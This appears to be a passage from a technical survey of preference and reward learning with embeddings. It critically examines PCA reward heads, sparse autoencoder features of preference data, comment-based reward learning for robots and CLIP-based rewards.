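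Luo and colleagues took five categories of criteria from RPR, including humour and scientific rigour, and adapted their method to each one as if it were a new user. They did the same on RewardBench with categories such as safety and reasoning. The "users" in these experiments are therefore kinds of task or criterion rather than individual people.

The table compares three methods. The single head is a linear layer trained on the same 550,000 pairs, with no adaptation. The random heads have weights drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution and go through the same adaptation as the PCA heads. The last two rows use Gemma-2-9B-it, an ordinary chat model without a reward head.

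| Embedding model and benchmark | Single head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2B reward model, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
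| Gemma-2-9B-it, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | – | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | – | 0.830 |

The PCA heads do best in every row, but the single head is an easy baseline because it uses none of the new user's examples. The random heads' improvement over the single head measures the effect of adaptation alone. On RPR with Gemma-2B, this is 0.134 of the PCA heads' total improvement of 0.186, or about 70%. The choice of PCA directions adds the remaining 0.052. With the two reward models, the PCA heads beat the better set of random heads by 0.017 to 0.056.

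The smallest improvement over the single head, 0.014 on RewardBench with Llama3-8B, could easily be noise. The PCA result had a standard deviation of 0.012 across different sets of adaptation examples, and the single head scored 0.862 in another of Luo and colleagues' comparisons.

PCA has a clearer advantage with Gemma-2-9B-it, especially on RPR, where the random heads score well below the single head. PCA improves on the single head by 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR. Luo and colleagues give these improvements as 7.8% and 26%, but those figures match the comparison with random heads.

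The PCA heads may outperform random heads because they keep more of the information in the user's examples. A hundred random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions capture on average about 5% of a vector's squared length. The leading components probably capture far more of a typical difference vector, because they are the directions in which responses differ most. Keeping more information would help even if no component corresponded to a human value.

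Luo and colleagues also tested an ensemble of trained heads, based on the method of Lee and colleagues. With the two reward models, the ensemble scored within about 0.01 of the single head on both benchmarks, probably because the trained heads were too similar for reweighting to matter. Luo and colleagues did not test the mean difference vector of the user's examples on its own. DRM adaptation approximates a restricted version of that mean, so comparing the two would be the most informative way to judge what PCA adds.

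With only three examples, the results were unstable, and using fewer heads sometimes worked better. On RewardBench, accuracy improved little with more than 15 examples.

### What the individual heads represent

Luo and colleagues also present the components as interpretable, each capturing a distinct human preference. Their main evidence comes from testing the first 100 components on each benchmark category. With the Gemma-2B reward model, the best component for humour scored 0.964, compared with 0.690 for the single head. The best for user-friendliness scored 0.798, compared with 0.506.

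These comparisons favour the components, because Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 using the same test labels that they report accuracy on. Each RPR category has only 80-odd pairs, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random on that many pairs would be expected to score about 0.64. The scores above are well beyond this, but 0.64 is too low a baseline because it assumes that guesses are independent from one pair to the next, and a fixed direction tends to rank similar pairs the same way. If most of the humorous responses also share an informal style, a random direction that happens to track informality could get nearly all of them right. The best of 100 random directions would be a better baseline, but Luo and colleagues do not report it.

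Even with this selection, the components did not always outperform the single head. For Gemma-2B, the best of the 100 tied with the single head on scientific rigour at 0.881 and scored lower on RewardBench's safety category, at 0.745 against 0.759.

High accuracy in a category also does not show what a component represents. In Gemma-2B, one component was the most accurate on humour and tied for most accurate on user-friendliness, and another was the most accurate on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The first might represent humour, informality or something else that the two categories share. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each component by hand to identify its meaning, and they suggest checking whether the last 100 are mostly noise.

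The first component had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks, which the paper presents as support for the link between PCA and preference learning. But the embeddings came from trained reward models, and reward training pushes chosen and rejected responses apart. This probably makes the reward direction one of the directions of greatest variance. If so, the first component can match the single head's accuracy, as it did on RewardBench (0.735 and 0.733 for Gemma-2B), without showing that PCA can find preferences in embeddings that had no reward training.

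There are mathematical reasons to doubt that principal components correspond to human values. PCA forces its components to be perpendicular, but the directions for qualities such as detail and accuracy may well not be. Also, when two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into a different pair. Sparse autoencoders are an alternative that does not require perpendicular features.

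Luo and colleagues also compare the head weights learned for different categories. The weights for storytelling correlate at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, while those for scientific rigour and RewardBench's chat category correlate at −0.46. The researchers suggest that scientific rigour may conflict with other human preferences. However, the weights depend mainly on each category's average difference vector. The correlations therefore describe how the responses in these test sets differ, and a language model wrote the RPR responses.

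### Adapting to real people

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptation with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record which person made each choice. Its method gives each user a direction made up of a shared part and a personal deviation. Unlike DRMs, it learns its basis directions from the labels.

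Eldagla and colleagues first had to correct the code of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method they used for comparison. LoRe's published code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Every difference vector therefore contained the same formatting difference, and held-out accuracy was about 0.98. After they formatted both sides identically, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the underlying reward model. Testing on held-out pairs could not reveal the mistake because those pairs had the same formatting difference.

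In their own method, the shared direction accounted for all of the improvement. On Community Alignment, removing the personal deviations changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.001. They also tried adapting the shared direction to 60 people whose choices were not used in training. Before adaptation, it was 0.029 more accurate than the underlying reward model, but adapting it with five pairs from each person lowered accuracy by 0.012. With more pairs, the drop shrank towards zero, but adaptation never improved accuracy.

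The method did work on synthetic users with strongly opposed tastes. In one test, each user's own direction was 91% accurate, compared with 52% for one direction shared by all users. Eldagla and colleagues therefore conclude that their method could not recover useful individual directions from the real data, not that people lack individual preferences.

They did not test DRMs, so a basis from PCA might do better. But the RPR results are weak evidence of this, because five examples chosen for humour all reflect a preference for the same quality, which makes their average difference vector informative. One person's five choices may depend on accuracy in one case and tone in another, so their average may be mostly noise.

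## Finding readable features in difference vectors with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another way to split difference vectors into several directions. Unlike PCA, it describes each pair using only a few of those directions. This suits preference data because two responses can differ in dozens of ways, but any one pair usually differs in only a few. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses an SAE to find what a preference dataset rewards, without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for.

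### From difference vectors to named features

Movva and colleagues embed the two responses in each pair, without the prompt, using a small OpenAI model whose embeddings have 1,536 coordinates. They randomly label the responses A and B, then subtract B's embedding from A's to get the difference vector z. The order of subtraction therefore doesn't depend on which response was chosen and which was rejected.

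The SAE approximates each difference vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂d₃₂.

Every pair in a dataset shares the same directions d but has its own feature values f. A single linear layer computes the feature values, and the SAE keeps only the strongest, so on average about four of the 32 are nonzero. Training adjusts this layer and the directions to make the approximation as close as possible. If d₃ stood for bulleted lists and d₁₇ for jokes, then z ≈ 0.6d₃ − 0.9d₁₇ would mean that A has more bulleted lists and fewer jokes than B.

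Most SAEs allow only positive feature values. With that restriction, Movva and colleagues found that the SAE learned two features for the same quality, one for its presence in A and one for its presence in B. Allowing negative values lets one feature represent both cases.

Thirty-two features is very few for an SAE. Increasing the number to 128 did not improve predictions of people's choices and produced more near-duplicate features, but on the Community Alignment dataset it raised the number of distinct, well-named features from 24 to 72. The choice of 32 therefore reflects how much detail Movva and colleagues wanted, not how many preferences people have.

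Movva and colleagues then name each feature. They show GPT-5 five pairs with high values of the feature and ask what distinguishes the two responses, repeating this with other pairs to get five candidate names. To check a name, they show a smaller language model 300 other pairs and ask which response in each pair fits the name better, or whether neither does. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. They keep the name with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

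This test is lenient, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical name accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a name.

By this test, an average of 19.6 of the 32 SAE features had acceptable names, compared with 12.7 of the 32 most variable embedding coordinates and 4.9 of the first 32 principal components.

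The last step brings in people's choices. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit the logistic regression

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βf + γℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. The intercept α does no harm here, because the random order makes A and B equally likely to win. Movva and colleagues also convert each result into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A shows more of the feature with pairs where B does.

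### Measurable and expressed preferences

The SAE and the naming step find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways paired responses consistently differ, without using people's choices. Expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which response people choose. If both responses in every pair are equally traditional in their values, no number of votes can show whether people prefer traditional answers.

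PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to have conversations about values, but they generated the responses differently. PRISM sampled from 21 language models, and its features mostly describe style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four responses with diverse values, and its features are more about content, such as budget or luxury recommendations and practical or spiritual advice. A developer could find such differences before paying for any annotations.

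Ignoring the choices can make predictions worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that features learned separately from the reward objective need not be relevant to preferences. An SAE learns the few features that best reconstruct the difference vectors, so it may miss a small difference that people care about. PCA has the same weakness. How much this matters varies by dataset. In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 well-named features predicted people's choices, but only 7 of 22 did in LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

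### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues compared a logistic regression on the SAE features with one on the full difference vectors and with a fine-tuned reward model. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned reward model | Full difference vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
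| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On average across the datasets, the SAE features achieved 84% of the full vectors' improvement over guessing and 67% of the reward model's. This is a good result for features with about four nonzero numbers per pair. But the percentage of the reward model's improvement varied widely, from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

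On HH-RLHF, the full difference vectors already score far below the reward model, so most of the drop in score occurs before the SAE is applied. Movva and colleagues suggest the missing information may include whether a response is correct for its prompt. They assume text embeddings hardly encode correctness, but did not test this directly.

They also checked the features against the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. The SAE never had access to these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The difference is large, though the baseline is also high. The judge also ignored direction, so if an annotator liked a response for discussing AI, the explanation would match the feature "does not discuss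 AI". The test is therefore better evidence that the features are relevant than that their coefficients have the right signs.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Each dataset has its own SAE, so Movva and colleagues could not compare coefficients directly across datasets. Instead, they picked 12 fairly general features and had a language model judge which response in a pair showed each feature more, using 10,000 pairs per dataset.

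Several preferences reversed between datasets. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, and Community Alignment annotators preferred responses that did not.

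The datasets conflict most sharply on safety. In HH-RLHF, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered the win rate by 31 points. Developers often combine preference datasets for training, which would partly cancel these opposing effects.

The coefficients describe correlations, so they do not show why people preferred a response. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. People may have disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability rather than environmentalism itself. For example, when one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand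 to protect the environment. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant, because it can learn features that correlate with people's choices without causing them.

### Changing the labels on unsafe choices

Movva and colleagues used the LMArena refusal feature to find individual labels they considered harmful. In the comparisons where the feature was strongest, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

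Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model, which raised safety accuracy to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

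The improvement is large for so few labels, though the model still got more than half the safety questions wrong. Some of it may come from adding 1,000 examples that favour refusal, not just from removing 1,000 that penalise it. Deleting the pairs instead would separate these effects. It is also unclear whether finding the pairs required an SAE, since a language model can identify refusals too, and Movva and colleagues used one for this in a different check. The SAE was mainly useful for showing that refusals were the problem before anyone had thought to search for them.

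The same relabelling changes LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by Elo rating. The ratings of 16 out of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. In both uses, relabelling replaces what people chose with what the developer thinks they should have chosen, though named features at least make that decision visible.

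### Weights for individual annotators

Movva and colleagues also used Community Alignment to measure how much people disagree about each feature. They gave each annotator a separate coefficient and assumed that these coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a large τ means that people disagree.

Writing in paragraphs instead of lists was the most divisive feature, with τ = 0.42. The next largest value was 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but 18% preferred paragraphs by the model's estimate.

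Movva and colleagues then personalised this one coefficient. They kept everything else at values fitted to other annotators, started each person's coefficient at the average, and adjusted it using that person's choices. With 16 conversations from each person, the AUC on that person's other conversations rose by 1.1%. When fewer conversations were available, choosing those where the responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

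The improvement is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found none on the same dataset when they adapted a whole preference direction to new people. The two experiments used different annotators and measures, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a few choices can plausibly determine one coefficient more reliably than a whole direction, particularly when people are known to disagree about that feature.

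Named features also let a developer decide what not to personalise. Annotators' politics predicted how they reacted to sustainability and to spiritual reflections, and adapting to those preferences could give people only answers they already agree with. Adapting only the format carries little of that risk.

### Sparse features inside reward models

SAEs can also split the hidden states of a language model or reward model into features. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama chat models. They compared how often each feature was active on chosen and on rejected responses, and kept the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They then projected each response's hidden state onto the directions of these 256 features and trained a small neural network to turn the projections into a score.

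The method needs only about 1,000 labelled pairs and trains less than 1% as many parameters as fine-tuned reward models. The table shows pairwise accuracy (%) for the method with Gemma-2-9B and for two alternatives, on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
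| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Random directions score within 3 points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy comes from the hidden states and the trained network. The whole hidden state scores as high as the SAE directions or slightly higher.

Liu and colleagues argue that the SAE directions generalise better. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a language model, results with the SAE version were 0.3 to 1.2 points better on all three datasets. The safety test sets had about 1,000 pairs each, so differences this small could be noise.

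If a reward model has a linear head w, its use of each SAE feature follows directly from the mathematics. Suppose the SAE approximates the last hidden state h as a sum of features, h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ, leaving out any constant offset. Then

w · h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ (w · dⱼ),

and w · dⱼ is the reward that one unit of feature j adds. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, computes these products, and notes that some of the reward remains unexplained because SAEs don't reconstruct hidden states perfectly.

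At earlier layers the formula does not apply, because later layers also process the features. Researchers can instead remove a feature while the model runs and measure how the reward changes. This tests causally what the model rewards, which a regression on people's choices cannot do. Riggs (2024) used this method on a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

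Many of the features were superficial. Removing one for "I don't know" raised a response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. The model also penalised web addresses heavily. A commenter on the post traced this to HH-RLHF's training pairs, where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response 940 times and only in the chosen one 199 times.

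Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the reward gap between two responses. Riggs studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, so less extreme pairs may depend on other features. The SAEs for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the hidden states less well, which is a problem for the formula above because it needs an SAE at the last layer. Another commenter asked whether reading and editing high-scoring responses would reveal the same flaws without an SAE, but the post does not include that comparison.

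The SAEs in these studies are far larger than the one with 32 features. Riggs used about 32,000 features per layer. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 65,536 features, most of them already named, on the hidden states of a Llama model that reads each text. Counting how often each feature appears in two collections of texts revealed larger differences between them than asking language models to compare the texts, which cost two to eight times as much. Using a large general SAE avoids training a new one for each dataset but leaves many more features to sort through.

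### Starting from words instead of vectors

A simpler approach is to ask a language model why people made their choices. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), told it which response the person had chosen, and asked for likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each applied to at least 1% of the pairs covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

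The 89% measures how many of GPT-4o's descriptions fit the categories, not how well the categories predict choices. To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs along with the original choice and asked them to select plausible reasons for it. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. The reasons are therefore believable, but people explaining a stranger's choice can be wrong in the same way as a language model.

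The categories are also broad, and none shows that visitors vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which also prompts a language model to explain individual pairs. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and each method's other features, 43 of the 50 SAE features predicted choices, compared with 28 from prompting. The prompted features did not capture LMArena visitors' preferences for unsafe responses and for headings and lists.

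Wojtowicz and colleagues combine the two approaches by describing dimensions in words and then finding matching directions. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in various pairs, and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. It then judges which of two options ranks higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then finds the direction vₖ in a frozen embedding that best predicts the scores for dimension k.

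To learn one person's preferences, they project each difference vector z, here chosen minus rejected, onto these directions. This gives a short vector u with entries vₖ · z. They then find the weights θ that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−θ · u)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where the sum runs over the person's choices. The last term pulls θ towards θ̄, which comes from the person's own corrections. After each choice, the program displays what it infers, for instance that the person loves suspense, and the person can accept, remove or change it.

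Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. Even without corrections, the named directions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But random directions are easy to beat here, since ten of them keep only about 0.2% of a typical vector's squared length. The named directions did better than ten principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

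The evidence for this method is weaker for chatbot responses, where 15 named directions captured 6% of the variance in difference vectors, about a seventh of what 15 principal components captured. The directions could still be useful despite capturing little variance, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test them on people's choices.

Letting people correct the inferences improved accuracy in most cases. Accepting or removing inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but had no significant effect on films. Adjusting each inference on a five-level scale added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, even when those corrections had not significantly improved predictions. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

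## Adding the embedding of written feedback to the embedding of an output

The methods so far start from a person's choice between two outputs and infer the reason for it. A person can also look at a single output and say what should change. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for robots to learn from such comments. If someone watches a robot arm and writes "move farther from the stove", the method adds the embedding of that sentence to the embedding of the arm's trajectory. The sum represents an imagined trajectory that is like the original but farther from the stove. The original and the imagined trajectory then form a preference pair.

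### Training the encoders

Adding a sentence's embedding to a trajectory's embedding only makes sense if both are in the same space and the sentence's embedding points in the direction of the change it describes. To create such a space, Yang and colleagues used triples of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't indicate which trajectory people prefer, so it can be "move faster" because B is faster than A, even if everyone would prefer a slow robot.

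A neural network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ, and T5, a language model from Google, turns the sentence into an embedding ψ. Training minimises the alignment loss

L = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with ψ in place of w. Each sentence gets its own direction, and B should lie further along it than A. An extra term keeps sentence embeddings close to length 1 and penalises trajectory embeddings longer than 1.

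The sentences described measurable features, such as the speed and height of the robot's gripper and its distance from objects. One simulator, Robosuite, had five features, and another, Meta-World, had three. GPT-3.5 expanded a short list of comments into more than 600 sentences for each simulator. On held-out trajectories and sentences, ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) was positive in 84.9% of cases in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, where guessing would give 50%.

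These figures come from training the trajectory encoder first and then fine-tuning both encoders together. When T5 stayed frozen, accuracy was only 76.3% and 73.4%. Training therefore creates much of the match between sentences and movements, and the results do not carry over to frozen embeddings.

The accuracy test is also fairly easy. The held-out sentences describe the same three to five features as the training sentences, so the test does not measure how well the model handles a comment about something new. A sentence also counts as correct if its embedding has a positive dot product with the true difference, which only requires an angle below 90 degrees. At 80 degrees, adding the sentence's embedding would move the trajectory's embedding mostly in an unrelated direction. Addition works only if φ_A + ψ lands near the embedding of a trajectory that differs from A in the way described,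 and neither the loss nor the accuracy measures this.

### Improving a trajectory one comment at a time

The simplest use of the shared space is to let a person correct the robot repeatedly. After each comment, the robot searches a fixed set of trajectories for the one with embedding φ′ that maximises

ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ‖),

where φ is the embedding of the current trajectory. The person then comments on the new trajectory, and the process repeats.

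Yang and colleagues ran this loop for 15 rounds with simulated users. The trajectories improved in both simulators but levelled off below the best available trajectory. They attribute this to each round ignoring all earlier comments, which means the robot can go back and forth between good trajectories. For example, "move faster" might lead to a fast trajectory close to the stove, and "move farther from the stove" might then lead back to a slow one.

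The formula makes this more likely because it favours trajectories far along ψ, even if they also differ from the original in other ways. Searching for the trajectory closest to φ + ψ would at least penalise unrelated changes.

### Learning a reward from comments

The second use of the space is to learn a reward function r from all of a person's comments. Yang and colleagues assume that each comment reveals two kinds of preference. The person prefers the imagined trajectory to the original, which gives the loss

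−log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)).

The person also chose this comment over others they could have made, so the change it describes is probably the one they wanted most. The method samples k other sentences, with embeddings ψ₁ to ψₖ, and adds the loss

−(1/k) Σⱼ log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψⱼ)).

In simulation, this approach learned the reward faster than ordinary comparisons did, and the two losses together worked better than either alone. But the second loss assumes that users are most likely to comment on whichever feature would bring the largest improvement, and the simulated users behaved that way. Real people may comment on whatever is easiest to notice.

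Yang and colleagues also tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by watching one trajectory and typing a comment, and another 20 by watching two trajectories and picking the better one. Half of the people did the comparisons first. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

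In the survey afterwards, which covered topics such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it, comments scored 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. Each query also took 11.3% less time with comments, even including typing. Ratings of the robot's chosen trajectories were significantly better overall with comments, although they fell between the fifth and tenth comments. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments.

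The study had only ten participants, who had already used written comments in an earlier experiment on improving trajectories. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this may have biased the results in an extended version of the work, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The comparison tests comments as a form of feedback, not the method of adding their embeddings, so another way of using the same comments might have worked as well.

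### What addition assumes

The embedding ψ depends only on the sentence, so "move farther from the stove" shifts every trajectory's embedding by the same vector, whether the arm is almost touching the stove or already on the other side of the kitchen. Researchers can test directly whether real embeddings have such constant offsets, and a later section covers those tests.

Steps also add up in any order and without limit. Adding "faster" and "higher" leads to the same point in either order, and adding "faster" ten times moves the embedding ten times as far as adding it once. A real arm has a top speed, and moving faster may make it harder to avoid the pan. The sum can therefore be a point that isn't the embedding of any possible trajectory.

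Adding the embedding of even one comment to a trajectory's embedding is likely to give a point outside the region where real trajectories lie. Training pushes each trajectory embedding φ to a length of at most 1, while each comment embedding ψ has a length of about 1. If φ and ψ are perpendicular, their sum is longer than ψ alone. If both have length 1, the sum stays within the limit only when the angle between them is at least 120 degrees. The reward model is therefore trained partly on points outside the region of real trajectories, but is then used to rank trajectories inside it.

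### Why the output drops out when the reward is linear

Suppose the reward is linear, so r(φ) = w · φ. The improvement that a comment brings is then

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = w · φ + w · ψ − w · φ = w · ψ.

The output's embedding cancels here and in the second loss, where the difference becomes w · (ψ − ψⱼ). Training depends only on the list of comments, so shuffling them among the trajectories would give exactly the same reward.

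This loses important information. Imagine a person who likes a medium speed, and who says "faster" to a slow robot and "slower" to a fast one. If the two sentences have opposite embeddings, ψ and −ψ, the first loss for the pair of comments is

−log σ(w · ψ) − log σ(−w · ψ),

which is lowest when w · ψ = 0. The linear reward concludes that the person doesn't care about speed.

A curved reward can represent this preference. For example, if speed s is the only coordinate, the reward is −(s − 5)², and "faster" adds 1 to s, then "faster" changes the reward by 9 − 2s. This raises the reward by 5 at a speed of 2 and lowers it by 7 at a speed of 8. In general, the improvement from feedback is the same for every output if and only if a continuous reward is linear, apart from an added constant. Adding feedback to an output therefore uses information about the output only if the reward is nonlinear.

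Yang and colleagues used a neural network for the reward, so the output could matter. Their simulations were a poor test of whether it did, because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of features, so whether a user wanted more or less of a feature never depended on the output. Shuffling real users' comments among the trajectories before training would show how much the network relies on the outputs.

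### Other ways to combine a comment with an output

A linear reward can still take account of the output if the comment enters the model differently. Hirota and colleagues assumed a linear reward when choosing which trajectory to show a person next, but they modelled how people choose their comments. In their model, the probability of a comment is proportional to

ψ · (φ* − φ),

where φ* is the embedding of the trajectory the person would like best. People tend to make comments that point from what they saw towards what they want. "Faster" is therefore more informative about a trajectory that was already fast, and the output does not cancel.

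In a study with another ten people, choosing informative trajectories in this way raised survey scores by 8.31% over choosing them at random. Hirota and colleagues still trained a neural network as the final reward. A version that kept the linear reward throughout did worse in simulation, but they attribute this to the version drawing new random weights in every round, so the result does not isolate the effect of using a linear reward.

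Another approach is to use the comment as a direction to measure along. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, asked for a comparison together with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their reward is θ · φ, where θ is the frozen embedding of a description of the task. They project each trajectory embedding onto the reason's embedding ψ and train the encoder so that this projected part explains the choice. The chosen trajectory's advantage in that part is

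(θ · ψ)(ψ · z) / ‖ψ‖²,

where z is the difference vector. The formula multiplies the comment by the difference between the outputs, so both matter even though the reward is linear. In one version of the method, a further loss pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for the two trajectories.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether reasons stop a reward model from learning the wrong feature. In simulated training tasks, the robot always had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours. The table shows pairwise accuracy (%) after the swap for models trained on images from two tasks.

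| Method | Picking up the larger cube | Pushing the larger cube |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.7 | 67.3 |
| Comparisons plus a separate loss for the reason | 29.0 | 81.3 |
| Projection onto the reason | 70.7 | 98.7 |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so the model trained on comparisons alone had mostly learned colour. The projection helped less when the models received numerical data about the scene instead of images, and on one of the four tasks in that setting it did slightly worse than comparisons alone. A program generated the comparisons and gave "the cube is larger" as the reason every time. People's reasons would vary more and sometimes be wrong.

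### Directions from a baseline description to a goal

Written descriptions can also define a preference direction without any comments or comparisons. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space and places matching ones close together. The basic method rewards a simulated robot by the cosine similarity between the embedding of an image of its current state and the embedding of a description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

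Much of an image has nothing to do with the goal, so Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖².

When α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. When α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts. Writing that position as

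t = (s − b) · (g − b) / ‖g − b‖²,

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, turns the reward into 1 − ½(1 − t)²‖g − b‖². Up to the goal, this ranks images exactly as the preference direction w = g − b would. Beyond the goal, the reward falls again.

This method computes the difference vector from two descriptions instead of two outputs. It assumes that the vector from the embedding of "a humanoid robot" to the embedding of "a humanoid robot kneeling" has roughly the same direction as the vector from the embedding of a picture of a standing robot to that of a kneeling robot. Yang and colleagues trained their encoders to produce this kind of match, while Rocamonde and colleagues relied on CLIP's existing training.

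The best-known results from this work use α = 0, so they do not test the direction. With plain cosine similarity and the largest public CLIP model, the simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, as judged by one of the researchers. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

The projection had mixed results. It brought the rewards for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models, and made the reward smoother in a simple task where a car has to climb a hill. It did not help on the three poses that had gone badly, and larger values of α made performance on them worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. If so, the difference between the baseline and goal embeddings would contain little information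 about these poses, and projecting onto it could not add any.

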